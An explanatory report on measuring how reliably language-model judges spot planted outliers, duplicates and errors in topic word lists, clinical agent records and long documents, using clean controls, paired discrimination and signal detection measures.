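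A tester can detect some of these errors without an answer key by checking whether the reported pairs are consistent. If A is the same concept as B, and B the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Llama paired "patient" with both "adult" and "child", which would make adults and children the same. In the printer topic, Qwen reported four pairs that linked "deskjet", "laserjet", "laserwriter" and "inkjet" in a ring, but if all four were one concept, there would be six pairs. A judge whose answers form chains like these is probably reporting related words.

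### The same problem between whole topics

Topic models can also produce duplicate topics, and researchers who want to merge them have to tell duplicates from similar topics in much the same way. *Similar but Not Redundant* (Denley, Nicol and Chantler, 2026) used models set to find about 320 topics in each of three collections: patents on light detectors, laser patents from defence companies, and Australian court cases. With so many topics, a lot of them look alike.

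Their method first gives each topic a label and a summary, and converts these into a numerical representation. It then selects pairs of topics whose similarity is at least 0.75 out of 1. For each pair, the language model GPT-4o reads the labels, the summaries and some sample documents, and decides whether to merge the topics. It considered 3,491 pairs and kept 83 per cent apart.

Merging pairs by similarity score alone would have given different results. "Contract Interpretation Principles" and "Statutory Interpretation Principles" scored 0.893, but GPT-4o kept them apart because they concern different areas of law. "Tax Assessment Objections" and "Taxation Objection Appeals" scored only 0.861, and GPT-4o merged them. The best single cutoff, 0.823, would have merged 73 per cent of the pairs that GPT-4o merged, but also 22 per cent of the pairs that GPT-4o kept apart. These percentages measure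 agreement with GPT-4o, which could be wrong about some pairs.

GPT-4o also had a fairly loose rule to follow. For the laser patents, Denley and colleagues told it to merge two topics if one was a specific variant of the other, so "Grating-Based Beam Combining" would merge with "Coherent Beam Combining". It would presumably have kept even more pairs apart if told to merge only topics that were exactly the same.

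Denley and colleagues compared their method with an older one in which the language model had to merge two topics at every step. In the laser collection, the older method merged five topics, including explosive detection and wavelength selection, into one on LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The resulting topic was called "Laser Targeting & Communication". Each merger made the topic broader, which made the next merger look more reasonable. Llama's answers about patients, adults and children have the same flaw on a smaller scale.

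A tester working with single words can use a similarity score to find possible duplicates, but not to confirm them. Xiao and colleagues provide further evidence for this in a comparison of several automatic scores with human similarity ratings of 659 word pairs. Scores from a large OpenAI model that represents text numerically had a correlation of only 0.347 with the human ratings. A score based on the words' positions in WordNet did better, at 0.620, but a person would still need to judge many of the pairs.

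### Duplicates of increasing difficulty, and near misses

A good test set has several kinds of duplicates, so that a tester can see where a judge begins to fail. It also needs near misses, words closely related to the anchor that name a different concept, which a good judge should leave unpaired. Without near misses, a judge that pairs any two related words could get a perfect detection rate.

The table gives one possible set, from the duplicates that should be easiest to those that should be hardest.

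| Kind of duplicate | Anchor | Planted duplicate | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | christmas | xmas | easter |
| Word form | pray | prayer | preach |
| Common synonym | rise | increase | fall |
| Synonym in one field | directory | folder | disk |

The last pair is a duplicate only in a topic about computers, and only if the posts use "directory" to mean a folder rather than a telephone directory. The pair is therefore a useful test of whether the judge takes the other words in the list into account.

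The order is a guess, because neither 2025 study reports results by kind of duplicate. There is some reason to expect synonyms to be hard, since *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that language models did persistently badly on them and better on broader and narrower terms. Those experiments concern how models represent words, so they only hint at how a judge will answer a direct question. If the pattern holds, a judge may find "marathon" and "run" more easily than a pair of true synonyms, and a strict test would penalise it for reporting the relation it recognises best.

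Near misses should relate to the anchor in different ways. Xiao and colleagues distinguish words of the same category, such as "coffee" and "beer", from words that have different roles in the same scene, such as "coffee" and "mug". A judge might reject one kind and accept the other. The near misses should also include opposites, given Llama's answer about disease and health. Words that merely share letters, such as "ink" and "inkjet", should be included because they expose a judge that relies on spelling.

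Some topics already contain both duplicates and near misses. For example, Xiao and colleagues reproduce a topic from a model of Reuters news articles whose top five words are rise, increase, fall, decline and drop. A judge should group the first two words and the last three, without linking the groups. Such lists are good for practising the rule but unsuitable for planting another duplicate, because every anchor already has at least one.

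The cleanest design uses each anchor twice, adding the duplicate to one copy of the list and the near miss to another, with everything else unchanged. If the judge pairs "rise" with "increase" in the first copy and leaves "fall" unpaired in the second, it has shown that it can tell a duplicate from a near miss. The near miss must not duplicate any other word in the list, so "fall" would be a bad choice if "decline" were already there.

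Two people should prepare the answer key before anyone runs the judge, using a written rule that defines what counts as a duplicate and what does not. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) provides a useful model. Its instructions for judging repeated paragraphs exclude those that cover related topics with different content and those that extend an earlier point. A rule for word lists would exclude opposites, members of the same category, parts of the same scene, and broader or narrower terms.

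Each person then works alone and marks every pair of words in the list that names the same concept. A list of eleven words has 55 pairs, but most are easy to judge. The two people should compare results on a few practice lists first and rewrite the rule if they often disagree. After that, the rule should stay fixed, including the language it is written in. When Ikeda and Ishikawa translated their language-model judge's instructions from Japanese into English and tested it on the same 398 pairs of notes, the share marked redundant fell from 5.8 to 0.3 per cent.

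The final answer key should include only pairs that both people agree on, and the tester should report how often they disagreed. Leaving out the disputed pairs makes the test fairer but also easier than ordinary use, where pairs like "god" and "jesus" are common. The tester can still give the disputed pairs to the judge and publish its answers separately, without scoring them. Users who want broader and narrower terms merged can then see whether the judge tends to merge them.

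## Wording the question and repeating it

Once the lists and answer key are ready, the tester has to decide what to ask the judge and how many times to ask it. Either decision can change the same judge's detection rate by several points. Tan and D'Souza asked their judges different sets of questions in ordinary evaluation and in the planted tests, and they reworded some of the questions between the two studies.

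| Study and task | Ordinary evaluation | Planted test |
|---|---|---|
| First, outliers | List the inconsistent words, using the rest of the list as context | List the inconsistent words |
| Second, outliers | List the inconsistent words | List the inconsistent words, or answer "No outliers" |
| First, duplicates | List all pairs that name exactly the same concept | Give the anchor's partner, or answer "None" |
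| Second, duplicates | List all pairs that name exactly the same concept | The ordinary question with the anchor added |

### Leading questions

In the first study's outlier test, the judge has to say which words are "not semantically consistent with the remaining words". This wording presumes that there are outliers. In the second study, Tan and D'Souza let the judge answer "No outliers".

Presuming that a list contains an outlier helps the judge in a planted test, because every list has one. Suppose a judge can identify the planted word in 70 of 100 lists and can only guess in the other 30. If it must name something and picks two of the eleven words at random in each of those 30 lists, it will name the planted word in about five of them. Its detection rate will then be about 75 per cent, because the rate doesn't penalise wrong words named alongside the right one. If it can answer "No outliers"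 and does so in all 30 lists, the rate will be 70 per cent. A cautious judge may score lower still, because it may also give that answer when it has only weak evidence for the planted word.

The lower figure is more useful. Many real topics have no outlier, and a judge that always finds one doesn't help distinguish them from topics that do. Tan and D'Souza allow an empty answer when they ask about malformed words, but not in their ordinary outlier question. Their judges may have reported some outliers in unaltered topics only because the question called for an answer. Such wording encourages an answer but doesn't force one. The ordinary duplicate question has no "none" option either, and Qwen still reported no pairs for the topic about clients and software.

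### Naming the anchor

Once the tester names the anchor, the judge has to check ten words instead of 55 pairs, so a random guess is right one time in ten. Naming the anchor can also make the duplicate easier to notice, because a judge may confirm at once that "xmas" means "christmas" but overlook the pair when it has to search the whole list.

The anchored question therefore tests whether the judge recognises a duplicate, while the ordinary duplicate count also depends on whether it notices one. The open question is probably harder, although neither study tested both questions on the same lists. A judge can also improve its chances on the open question by reporting many pairs. Reporting five random pairs out of 55 gives it about the same chance of including the planted pair as guessing the anchor's partner once.

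Both versions of the question are worth asking. A judge that finds 90 per cent of duplicates with the anchor and 60 per cent without it can recognise synonyms but searches for them badly. The user could then replace the one open question about each topic with ten anchored questions, one for each word. If a judge fails both versions, the user needs to give it a clearer definition of a duplicate or choose a different judge.

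### Testing the question that will be used

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. By that standard, both 2025 studies tested questions that were similar but not identical to their ordinary ones. The difference is a problem for outliers in the second study, because the judge is allowed to decline to answer in the test but not in ordinary use. A judge that was restrained in the test may therefore name more words in ordinary use.

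The tester asks the judge the ordinary question, word for word, about the altered list and checks whether the reply includes the planted word. For duplicates, the tester asks for all pairs and checks whether the planted pair is among them. If the ordinary question lacks a "none" option, the tester should add one and use the new version for every list. A neutral version for outliers might read: "Some of these lists contain words that do not fit the theme, and some contain none. List every word that does not fit, or answer 'none'."

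More detailed instructions may also help. Choi and colleagues gave seven judges prompts with small changes, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and no judge was consistent on every criterion. In a follow-up on ratings of dialogue, more detailed instructions made most of the judges' measurements steadier but did little to help the judges separate good replies from bad ones. This is a reason to include the answer key's written rule for duplicates in the question.

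### How much rewording changes

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) made the most careful measurement, in *JudgeSense*. They showed 880 items to 25 judges, using one wording twice and an equivalent wording twice. In one pair, they asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and then whether it was "accurate". To account for how much a judge varies by itself, they subtracted the agreement between two runs of the same wording from the agreement between different wordings. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by between 3 and 6 points on three tasks with only two possible answers.

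One of the judges was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the Llama in the first topic study, though perhaps a different version. It gave the same 250 coherence ratings when asked again with the same wording, but changed a third of them when the wording changed, so repeating the question alone would not have revealed this instability.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a larger effect. They used five wordings of each prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The judges' kappa was 0.89 with a fixed wording and almost no randomness, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80. The judges were more consistent when judging whether the evidence supported an answer (0.69) than when judging the overall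 quality of a dialogue (0.26).

None of these experiments used topic words. Finding a planted word such as "Shakespeare" has a clear right answer, so it is closer to the tasks on which wording mattered least. Rating coherence from 1 to 3, as in ordinary evaluation, is closer to the task on which wording mattered most. Finding duplicates probably falls in between, because the answer depends on how strictly the judge reads "exact same concept".

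A tester can measure the effect of rewording by running each of two wordings twice on the same 100 lists. If a judge gives the same result on 95 lists when the wording stays the same and on 80 when it changes, the rewording accounts for about 15 lists. Comparing the two detection rates isn't enough, because they can be equal even if the misses fall on different lists. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that a judge whose results often change between identical runs can look insensitive to wording, because a new wording can't reduce the agreement much further. They don't interpret the difference when a judge's results match in less than 90 per cent of same-wording comparisons.

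The tester should choose the final wording by comparing candidates on practice lists. Trying five wordings on the real test and reporting the best one would inflate the detection rate.

### Five runs and a vote

Language models usually choose each word of a reply partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In their second study, Tan and D'Souza set the temperature to 0.7 and decided every yes-or-no judgement by the same three-out-of-five vote as the outlier count.

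At a temperature of 0.7, a single run is quite noisy. When Subasic and colleagues repeated a fixed wording at that temperature, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about as far as when they changed the wording. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

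Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but it can make the judge worse. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), turning off random sampling lowered accuracy against human ratings for both models tested. The majority answer from three runs was more accurate than expected from a single run.

The effect of the five-run vote is easy to calculate if the runs are independent. When a judge flags a word with probability p in each run, the chance that it does so in at least three of the five is:

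10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five flags.

| Flagged in a single run | Flagged after the vote |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Voting strengthens whatever the judge does more than half the time and suppresses the rest, which helps against guesses. Suppose a leading question forces a judge to name one word in a sound list of ten, and it picks at random. Every run will contain a false flag, but a word will collect three votes in only about 9 out of 100 lists.

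The table applies to a single word, but a detection rate is an average over many words. If half of the planted words have a 90 per cent chance of detection per run and the other half have a 30 per cent chance, the single-run rate is 60 per cent. The vote raises the chance to 99 per cent for the easier words and lowers it to 16 per cent for the harder ones, so the overall rate drops to 58 per cent. If the judge always finds 60 per cent of the words and never finds the rest, the rate stays at 60 per cent after the vote.

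Five runs may also be too few for borderline cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose between the two answers in each pair 50 times, at temperature 1. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict of all 50, and 15 runs on the most variable questions. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so an easy planted outlier should need fewer runs.

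### What repetition can't remove

More runs reduce chance variation because the random choices differ each time, but if the judge repeats the same misunderstanding, the vote makes the error look more certain. A judge that takes "adobe" for a kind of brick will flag it in the printer topic in run after run, and a judge that treats related words as identical will keep pairing "patient" with "adult".

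Two experiments with scores show that averaging repeated judgments reduces random scatter but does not remove a steady error. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of a judge's five scores for one item grew from 0.07 to 1.01 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. The average scores still ranked the 30 items about equally well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers a steady error, a judge's tendency to mark essays too harshly or too generously. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 shifted the average severity of each of 11 judges by no more than 9 points in 1,000. The paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

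Repeating the same prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. Yagubyan ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts in a quarter of the cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance because the answers were close, but 20 runs should have removed much of the random variation.

One response is to vary the wording between runs. Asking five wordings once each takes as many calls as asking one wording five times, and the vote then covers some of the variation between wordings as well as some of the variation between runs. Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts across wordings made judges considerably more robust. A selective version of their method kept 86 per cent of the benefit at about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times. The user would have to evaluate real topics with the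 same set of wordings, or the test would again apply to a different procedure from the one being used. Varying the wording doesn't help when the judge misunderstands a word such as "adobe" under every wording.

### The same Llama in both studies

One judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, took the planted tests in both 2025 studies, and its detection rates changed.

| Planted defect | Collection | First study | Second study |
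|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Newsgroup posts | 81% | 92% |
| Duplicate | Agricultural abstracts | 74% | 85% |
| Outlier | Newsgroup posts | 81% | 86% |
| Outlier | Agricultural abstracts | 85% | 83% |

If each rate comes from 100 independent lists, the margin of error on each change is roughly 9 to 11 percentage points. Both changes for outliers are well within that margin. The two rises for duplicates average 11 points, and the margin of error on that average is about 7 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them.

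Tan and D'Souza kept the same judge model but changed almost everything else, including the prompts, the planted words and the topic models, which they trained on newly prepared texts. The duplicate question may have become clearer. In the first study, the judge read a general question about which words share a concept and then had to complete a sentence about the anchor. The second version is closer to the ordinary question. But the new duplicates may also have been easier, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

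Voting in the planted tests is another possible cause. In the first study, Tan and D'Souza describe the three-out-of-five rule only for the ordinary outlier count, and they give no temperature. In the second, they state the rule for yes-or-no judgements in general. They don't say in either paper whether a planted word counts as found when three runs name it, or whether they averaged the runs. Anyone reproducing the rates would need to check their released code.

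The difference could be large. Suppose the first study scored single runs, the second scored votes, and every planted word was equally hard to detect. Voting alone would then raise the duplicate rates from 81 to 95 per cent and from 74 to 89 per cent, more than they actually rose. But it would also raise the outlier rates to 95 and 97 per cent, when in fact they barely moved. Voting could explain both results only if Llama missed much the same outliers in every run. This explanation rests on a calculation from the published rates, and Tan and D'Souza report nothing that would confirm or exclude it. Publishing the raw replies and both the single-run and voted rates would have settled the question.

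## Counting false alarms as well as detections

A judge's raw reply often contains more than the planted word. Given a renewable-energy topic containing "Shakespeare", one judge may name only "Shakespeare", while another also names three words that belong in the topic. In their first study, Tan and D'Souza give both judges the same credit because they count a detection regardless of what else the judge flags.

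The rule is fair to a judge that also finds a natural defect such as "bug", but it gives a perfect score to a judge that names all eleven words of every list. A judge that picks words at random gains about 9 percentage points with each extra word it names. The second study's duplicate test, which ignores extra pairs, has the same weakness, because a judge could pair the anchor with all ten other words. The first study's version allows only one partner, but it doesn't penalize a judge for never answering "None", since every list contains a duplicate.

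Some judges flag nearly everything. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested several judges on records of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 with a planted fault and 100 without. One judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 records. It found 99 per cent of the faults but also flagged every correct record.

### Clean controls

To expose such a judge, the tester also shows it clean controls. Suppose a tester has 100 lists and shows the judge each one twice, once with a planted duplicate and once without. Each time, the tester asks which word names the same concept as the anchor. The replies fall into four groups:

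| | Duplicate planted | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Judge names a duplicate | 80 (detections) | 35 (false alarms) |
| Judge answers "None" | 20 (misses) | 65 (correct passes) |

The detection rate is 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 35 per cent. Neither 2025 study reports a false-alarm rate for its planted tests.

For outliers, the tester can measure false alarms as the share of clean lists in which the judge flags at least one word, or as the share of sound words it flags. The two rates can differ widely. For example, a judge that flags 5 per cent of sound words, independently of one another, will flag at least one word in about 40 per cent of clean ten-word lists.

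The clean copy of the list shows which words the judge flags when there is no obvious outlier, provided that the question, the temperature and the voting rule stay the same. Counting only the extra words flagged in the altered list can miss false alarms, because an obvious outlier can change how the judge treats the other words. A judge that tends to name only one odd word may stop at "Shakespeare", although it would have named "claim" or "fact" if "Shakespeare" had not been there.

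### Sensitivity and criterion

With both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, a tester can separate a judge's skill from its readiness to flag words. Suppose the judge weighs the evidence that each word doesn't belong and flags the word if that evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence is usually stronger for planted outliers than for sound words, but the two groups overlap. For example, "adobe" belongs in the printer topic but may look odder there than some planted outliers do. Lowering the threshold therefore leads the judge to flag more planted outliers and more sound words.

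Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, represents the two groups as bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

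d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [ z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]

The function z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of 1, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets calculate z with the function NORM.S.INV.

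For the judge in the table above, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(35%) is −0.39, so its d′ is 1.23 and its criterion is −0.23. A negative criterion means a judge flags readily, and a positive one means it is cautious. A judge that can't tell defective lists from clean ones flags both equally often, so its d′ is 0 however many defects it flags.

The next table shows three judges with the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2, and different criteria.

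| Criterion | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |

Ranked by detection rate, the third judge looks much better than the first, although they separate good words from bad equally well.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pair of models on When2Call, which tests whether a model uses tools, such as a search function, at the right times. The small models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), a measure that gives equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that don't. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues retrained four models in a way that shifted their criteria without significantly changing their sensitivity.

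The criterion can reflect a preference for a particular answer as well as a threshold. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions so that "no" meant acting instead of holding back. Three Qwen3.5 models and one GLM model that had seemed cautious turned out mainly to prefer the answer "no". A judge that often replies "No outliers" could have the same preference. The tester can check by asking, for some of the lists, whether all the words fit.

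*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that, in 168,000 trials with three models on factual questions, changing the temperature altered both a model's sensitivity and its criterion, or how cautious it is. This is probably because temperature changes the answers as well as the confidence behind them. A false-alarm rate measured at one temperature therefore can't be used as the rate at another.

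### The first study's judges, recalculated

The first study has no clean controls, but its ordinary evaluation shows how many words each judge flags in unaltered lists. In newsgroup topics from the four 50-topic models, Mistral flagged an average of 0.80 words in every ten as outliers, Llama 1.36 and Qwen 2.11. If all these flags were wrong, the false-alarm rates would be about 8, 14 and 21 per cent of words.

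On the same unaltered lists, the judges also reported that 2.35, 3.60 and 1.41 words in ten had a duplicate. Because Tan and D'Souza drew their anchors at random, these counts give an estimate of how often each judge would name a partner for an anchor that has none.

The table combines these rates with the detection rates for newsgroup topics. Tan and D'Souza do not report the last three columns, which are calculated from their figures, assuming that every flag on an unaltered list was a false alarm.

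| Planted defect | Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Mistral | 77% | 8% | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| Outlier | Llama | 81% | 14% | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Outlier | Qwen | 90% | 21% | 2.1 | −0.24 |
| Duplicate | Mistral | 37% | 23% | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Duplicate | Llama | 81% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.26 |
| Duplicate | Qwen | 84% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.04 |

On outliers, Qwen's detection rate is 13 points above Mistral's, but their sensitivities (d′) are almost identical. With 100 planted words per judge, the margin of error on each d′ is about 0.3, which is larger than the differences between the judges. Their criteria for flagging a word differ much more. Mistral is cautious while Qwen flags readily, so Qwen's higher detection rate may reflect a lower threshold rather than greater skill. The d′ values on the agricultural abstracts are also close, at 2.3, 2.1 and 2.3.

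Tan and D'Souza describe Qwen as applying a stricter standard of consistency to the words than Mistral, but they don't connect this difference with Qwen's higher score on the planted test.

Duplicates show the opposite pattern. Llama and Qwen found almost the same share of planted duplicates (81 and 84 per cent), but Llama reported more than twice as many as Qwen in lists with none planted. Qwen therefore looks clearly better, which isn't apparent from the detection rates alone. Qwen flags outliers readily but is close to neutral on duplicates, so a judge's criterion can differ between tasks.

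The assumption behind these figures is weakest for outliers, because some of the judges' flags were correct. For example, all three flagged "drug" in a topic about keyboards and windows. Other cases are harder to decide. One topic consists of interested, book, advance, fax, printer, print, email, address, mail and mailing. Mistral flagged only "fax", while Llama also flagged "printer" and "print", and Qwen flagged "fax" and "advance". "Advance" may come from "thanks in advance", which would fit a topic about asking people to reply by email.

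The ranking depends on how many such flags were right. If each judge correctly flagged an average of half a word per list, d′ would be about 2.6 for Mistral and 2.2 for Llama and Qwen. If half of Mistral's flags and three quarters of Qwen's were right, d′ would be 2.8 for Qwen and 2.5 for Mistral. The duplicate figures are more reliable, since almost none of the pairs that Tan and D'Souza print from unaltered lists are true duplicates.

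The judges also answered differently worded questions in the two settings. The outlier counts come from a five-run vote, which removes many occasional false alarms. If the planted test scored single runs, the false-alarm rates in the table are too low for a fair comparison, and the d′ values for outliers are too high. The recalculation therefore shows only that the published detection rates are compatible with the three judges being equally good at finding outliers.

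### Comparing each list with its own copy

Since each clean control is a copy of a defective list, the tester can also compare the judge's two replies list by list. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the defective copy, minus the share in which it flags only the clean one:

Δ = (pairs with only the defective copy flagged − pairs with only the clean copy flagged) / all pairs

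Suppose the judge with 80 detections and 35 false alarms flagged both copies of 30 lists, only the defective copy of 50, only the clean copy of 5, and neither copy of 15. Its Δ is (50 − 5) / 100, or 0.45. This equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, because pairs with the same verdict on both copies cancel out in the subtraction. A judge that flags every list, or none, scores 0.

Pairing each faulty record with its correct original gives each defect the right control. Mohammadi's experiment shows why this matters. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six fault types left that reply unchanged. For instance, an agent could issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible and then send the same message. For these faults, the judge read the same text in the faulty record and the correct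 original, so it could not tell them apart.

The judge still flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type, but Δ was 0 for all four types when each faulty record was compared with its own original. Comparing the detection rates with the judge's false-alarm rate over all correct records, which was 33 per cent, would wrongly suggest that it detected some types quite well. Those types occurred only in refund cases, where the judge tended to flag correct replies too. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the detection rates fell to between 20 and 26 per cent, and Δ was still 0.

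If a judge flags more words in topics from tweets than in topics from scientific abstracts, outliers planted in the tweet topics will seem easier to find. Correcting for this requires measuring false alarms on copies of the same topics without planted words, because a general false-alarm rate doesn't account for the difference between topics.

A judge can't flag "Shakespeare" in a control copy that doesn't contain it, so the tester can't compare its verdicts on that word across the pair. Comparing whether the judge flagged anything in each copy works poorly if the list already contains a natural outlier such as "bug", because a good judge will flag both copies and get no credit for "Shakespeare". One solution is to add an eleventh word to the control as well, but one that fits the topic. For example, one copy of the printer topic could get "viewsonic" and the other "cartridge". The tester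 then scores only the added words, so natural defects elsewhere in the list matter much less.

Comparing whole lists is still useful because it tests whether a judge can tell which lists contain an outlier. A judge could be good at finding the outlier in a list known to have one, yet useless for this task. Mohammadi's smaller judge flagged practically every record, so its verdicts did not show which records were faulty, but it named the exact faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty records it flagged.

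Unlike d′, paired discrimination (Δ) doesn't assume bell curves, but it depends on the judge's criterion. A judge with a d′ of 2 has a Δ of 0.68 if its criterion is 0, and 0.48 if its criterion is 1. Very cautious judges therefore look worse on Δ than on d′, so it makes sense to publish the detection and false-alarm rates along with either measure.

### Planted errors in clinical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used paired discrimination in a setting where misses and false alarms are both clearly harmful. It drew on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks in which an AI agent uses a simulated record system to look up de-identified patient records and may order drugs, tests or referrals. Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks and assembled 193 correct action records, all of which passed both a strict rule-based check and the benchmark's own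 grader. Agents produced 137 of these, and Ghafouri scripted the other 56, including nearly all those with medication orders.

Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies with one error each. There were eight types of error:

- an action on the wrong patient;
- a dose ten times too high or too low;
- a wrong unit;
- a test result that the agent ignored;
- a required laboratory check that the agent skipped;
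- a misreported value;
- an order that the agent claimed to have placed but had not;
- a wrong code for a drug, test or referral.

Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a reported number. Like "cartridge" in the printer topic, they check that judges react to the error rather than to any change. The harmless edits made little difference to the results. Six openly available models judged all 669 records under eight combinations of instructions and visible information, giving 32,112 verdicts.

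When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of the correct records. Their Δ was −0.01 for errors that left the answer unchanged and 0.01 for errors that changed it. A Δ near zero was inevitable for the unchanged answers, which showed no sign of the error. The judges could see the changed answers, but without the patient's data they had no way to check whether a reported value was right.

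The judges' detection rate alone would have given a very different impression. Ghafouri put 12 of the errors, mostly large dosing errors, in the highest category of potential harm, and the judges flagged these 89 per cent of the time. But all 12 belonged to types that left the final answer unchanged, so the judges had flagged text identical to that of a correct record.

The judges did much better with more information. When they also saw the agent's actions, Δ rose to 0.49 for errors that left the answer unchanged, but they still flagged 44 per cent of correct records. When they saw the full record, including the data that the patient-record system had returned, Δ was 0.80 and the false-alarm rate was 8 per cent. The judges missed none of the 12 most dangerous errors when they saw the actions without the returned data, but missed 8 per cent of them when they saw the full record, so a comparison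 based only on these misses would favour the less informed judges.

The next table shows the results for each judge when it was given the full record and told to check every step. The d′ and c values were calculated for this report from Ghafouri's published rates. Δ differs slightly from the gap between the two rates because a correct record with several faulty copies counts once for each copy.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Δ | d′ | c |
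|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The larger gpt-oss model found 25 percentage points more errors than the smaller one, but their sensitivities (d′) are about the same, because the smaller model flags errors much less readily. The smaller model's d′ is imprecise, since a false-alarm rate that rounds to 1 per cent could give anything from 2.7 to 3.1. Qwen3 8B's detection rate of 87 per cent overstates its sensitivity, because it has the second-highest false-alarm rate and a clearly lower d′. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, did worse than the general model. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses,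 and no other judge missed any.

Δ also varied with the type of error, from between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes to only 0.45 for misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a record safe. Nine of them included the fact that the reported value contradicted the patient's record, yet the judge still didn't flag it. The problem in those cases was the judge's criterion for flagging rather than its ability to detect the error. Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18.

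When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most warnings are wrong. Ghafouri calculated that if 1 per cent of records were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. At 5 per cent, the share would rise to 63 per cent. These results come from one simulated record system and fairly short tasks, and no clinician reviewed the harm categories.

### Contradictions planted in documents

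Clean controls also changed the interpretation of an experiment with much longer texts. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted four contradictions in each of four documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence. Each contradiction was between two distant sections. In the licence, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration, while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive power over disputes about termination. Fukui also measured false alarms on copies without the contradictions.

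Ten model configurations reviewed the documents in two ways. Either a single model read the whole text, or five copies of the model each read a few sections and the system combined their reviews into one report. Another language model, which had the answer key, decided whether each report identified the planted contradictions. Nine configurations found between 62 and 79 per cent of them when one model read the whole text, but no more than 26 per cent when the work was divided. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, found few either way.

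Fukui calculated d′ and c for the divided reviews. Across five successive configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, the detection rate rose from about 6 to 26 per cent, while the false-alarm rate rose from 1 to 9 per cent. The criterion, c, fell from 1.86 to 0.96, and d′ was 0.59 for the first configuration and 0.66 for the last. Fukui concludes that the later models mainly had a lower threshold for reporting a problem, and that this increased both detections and false alarms.

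The shift in criterion is well supported, but the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. Fukui added this analysis after seeing the data. The d′ values between the first and last configurations varied (0.25, 0.12 and 0.42). The first configuration raised only one false alarm in 96 opportunities, which makes its d′ very uncertain. Even if every verdict were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the first and last d′ values would be about 0.8.

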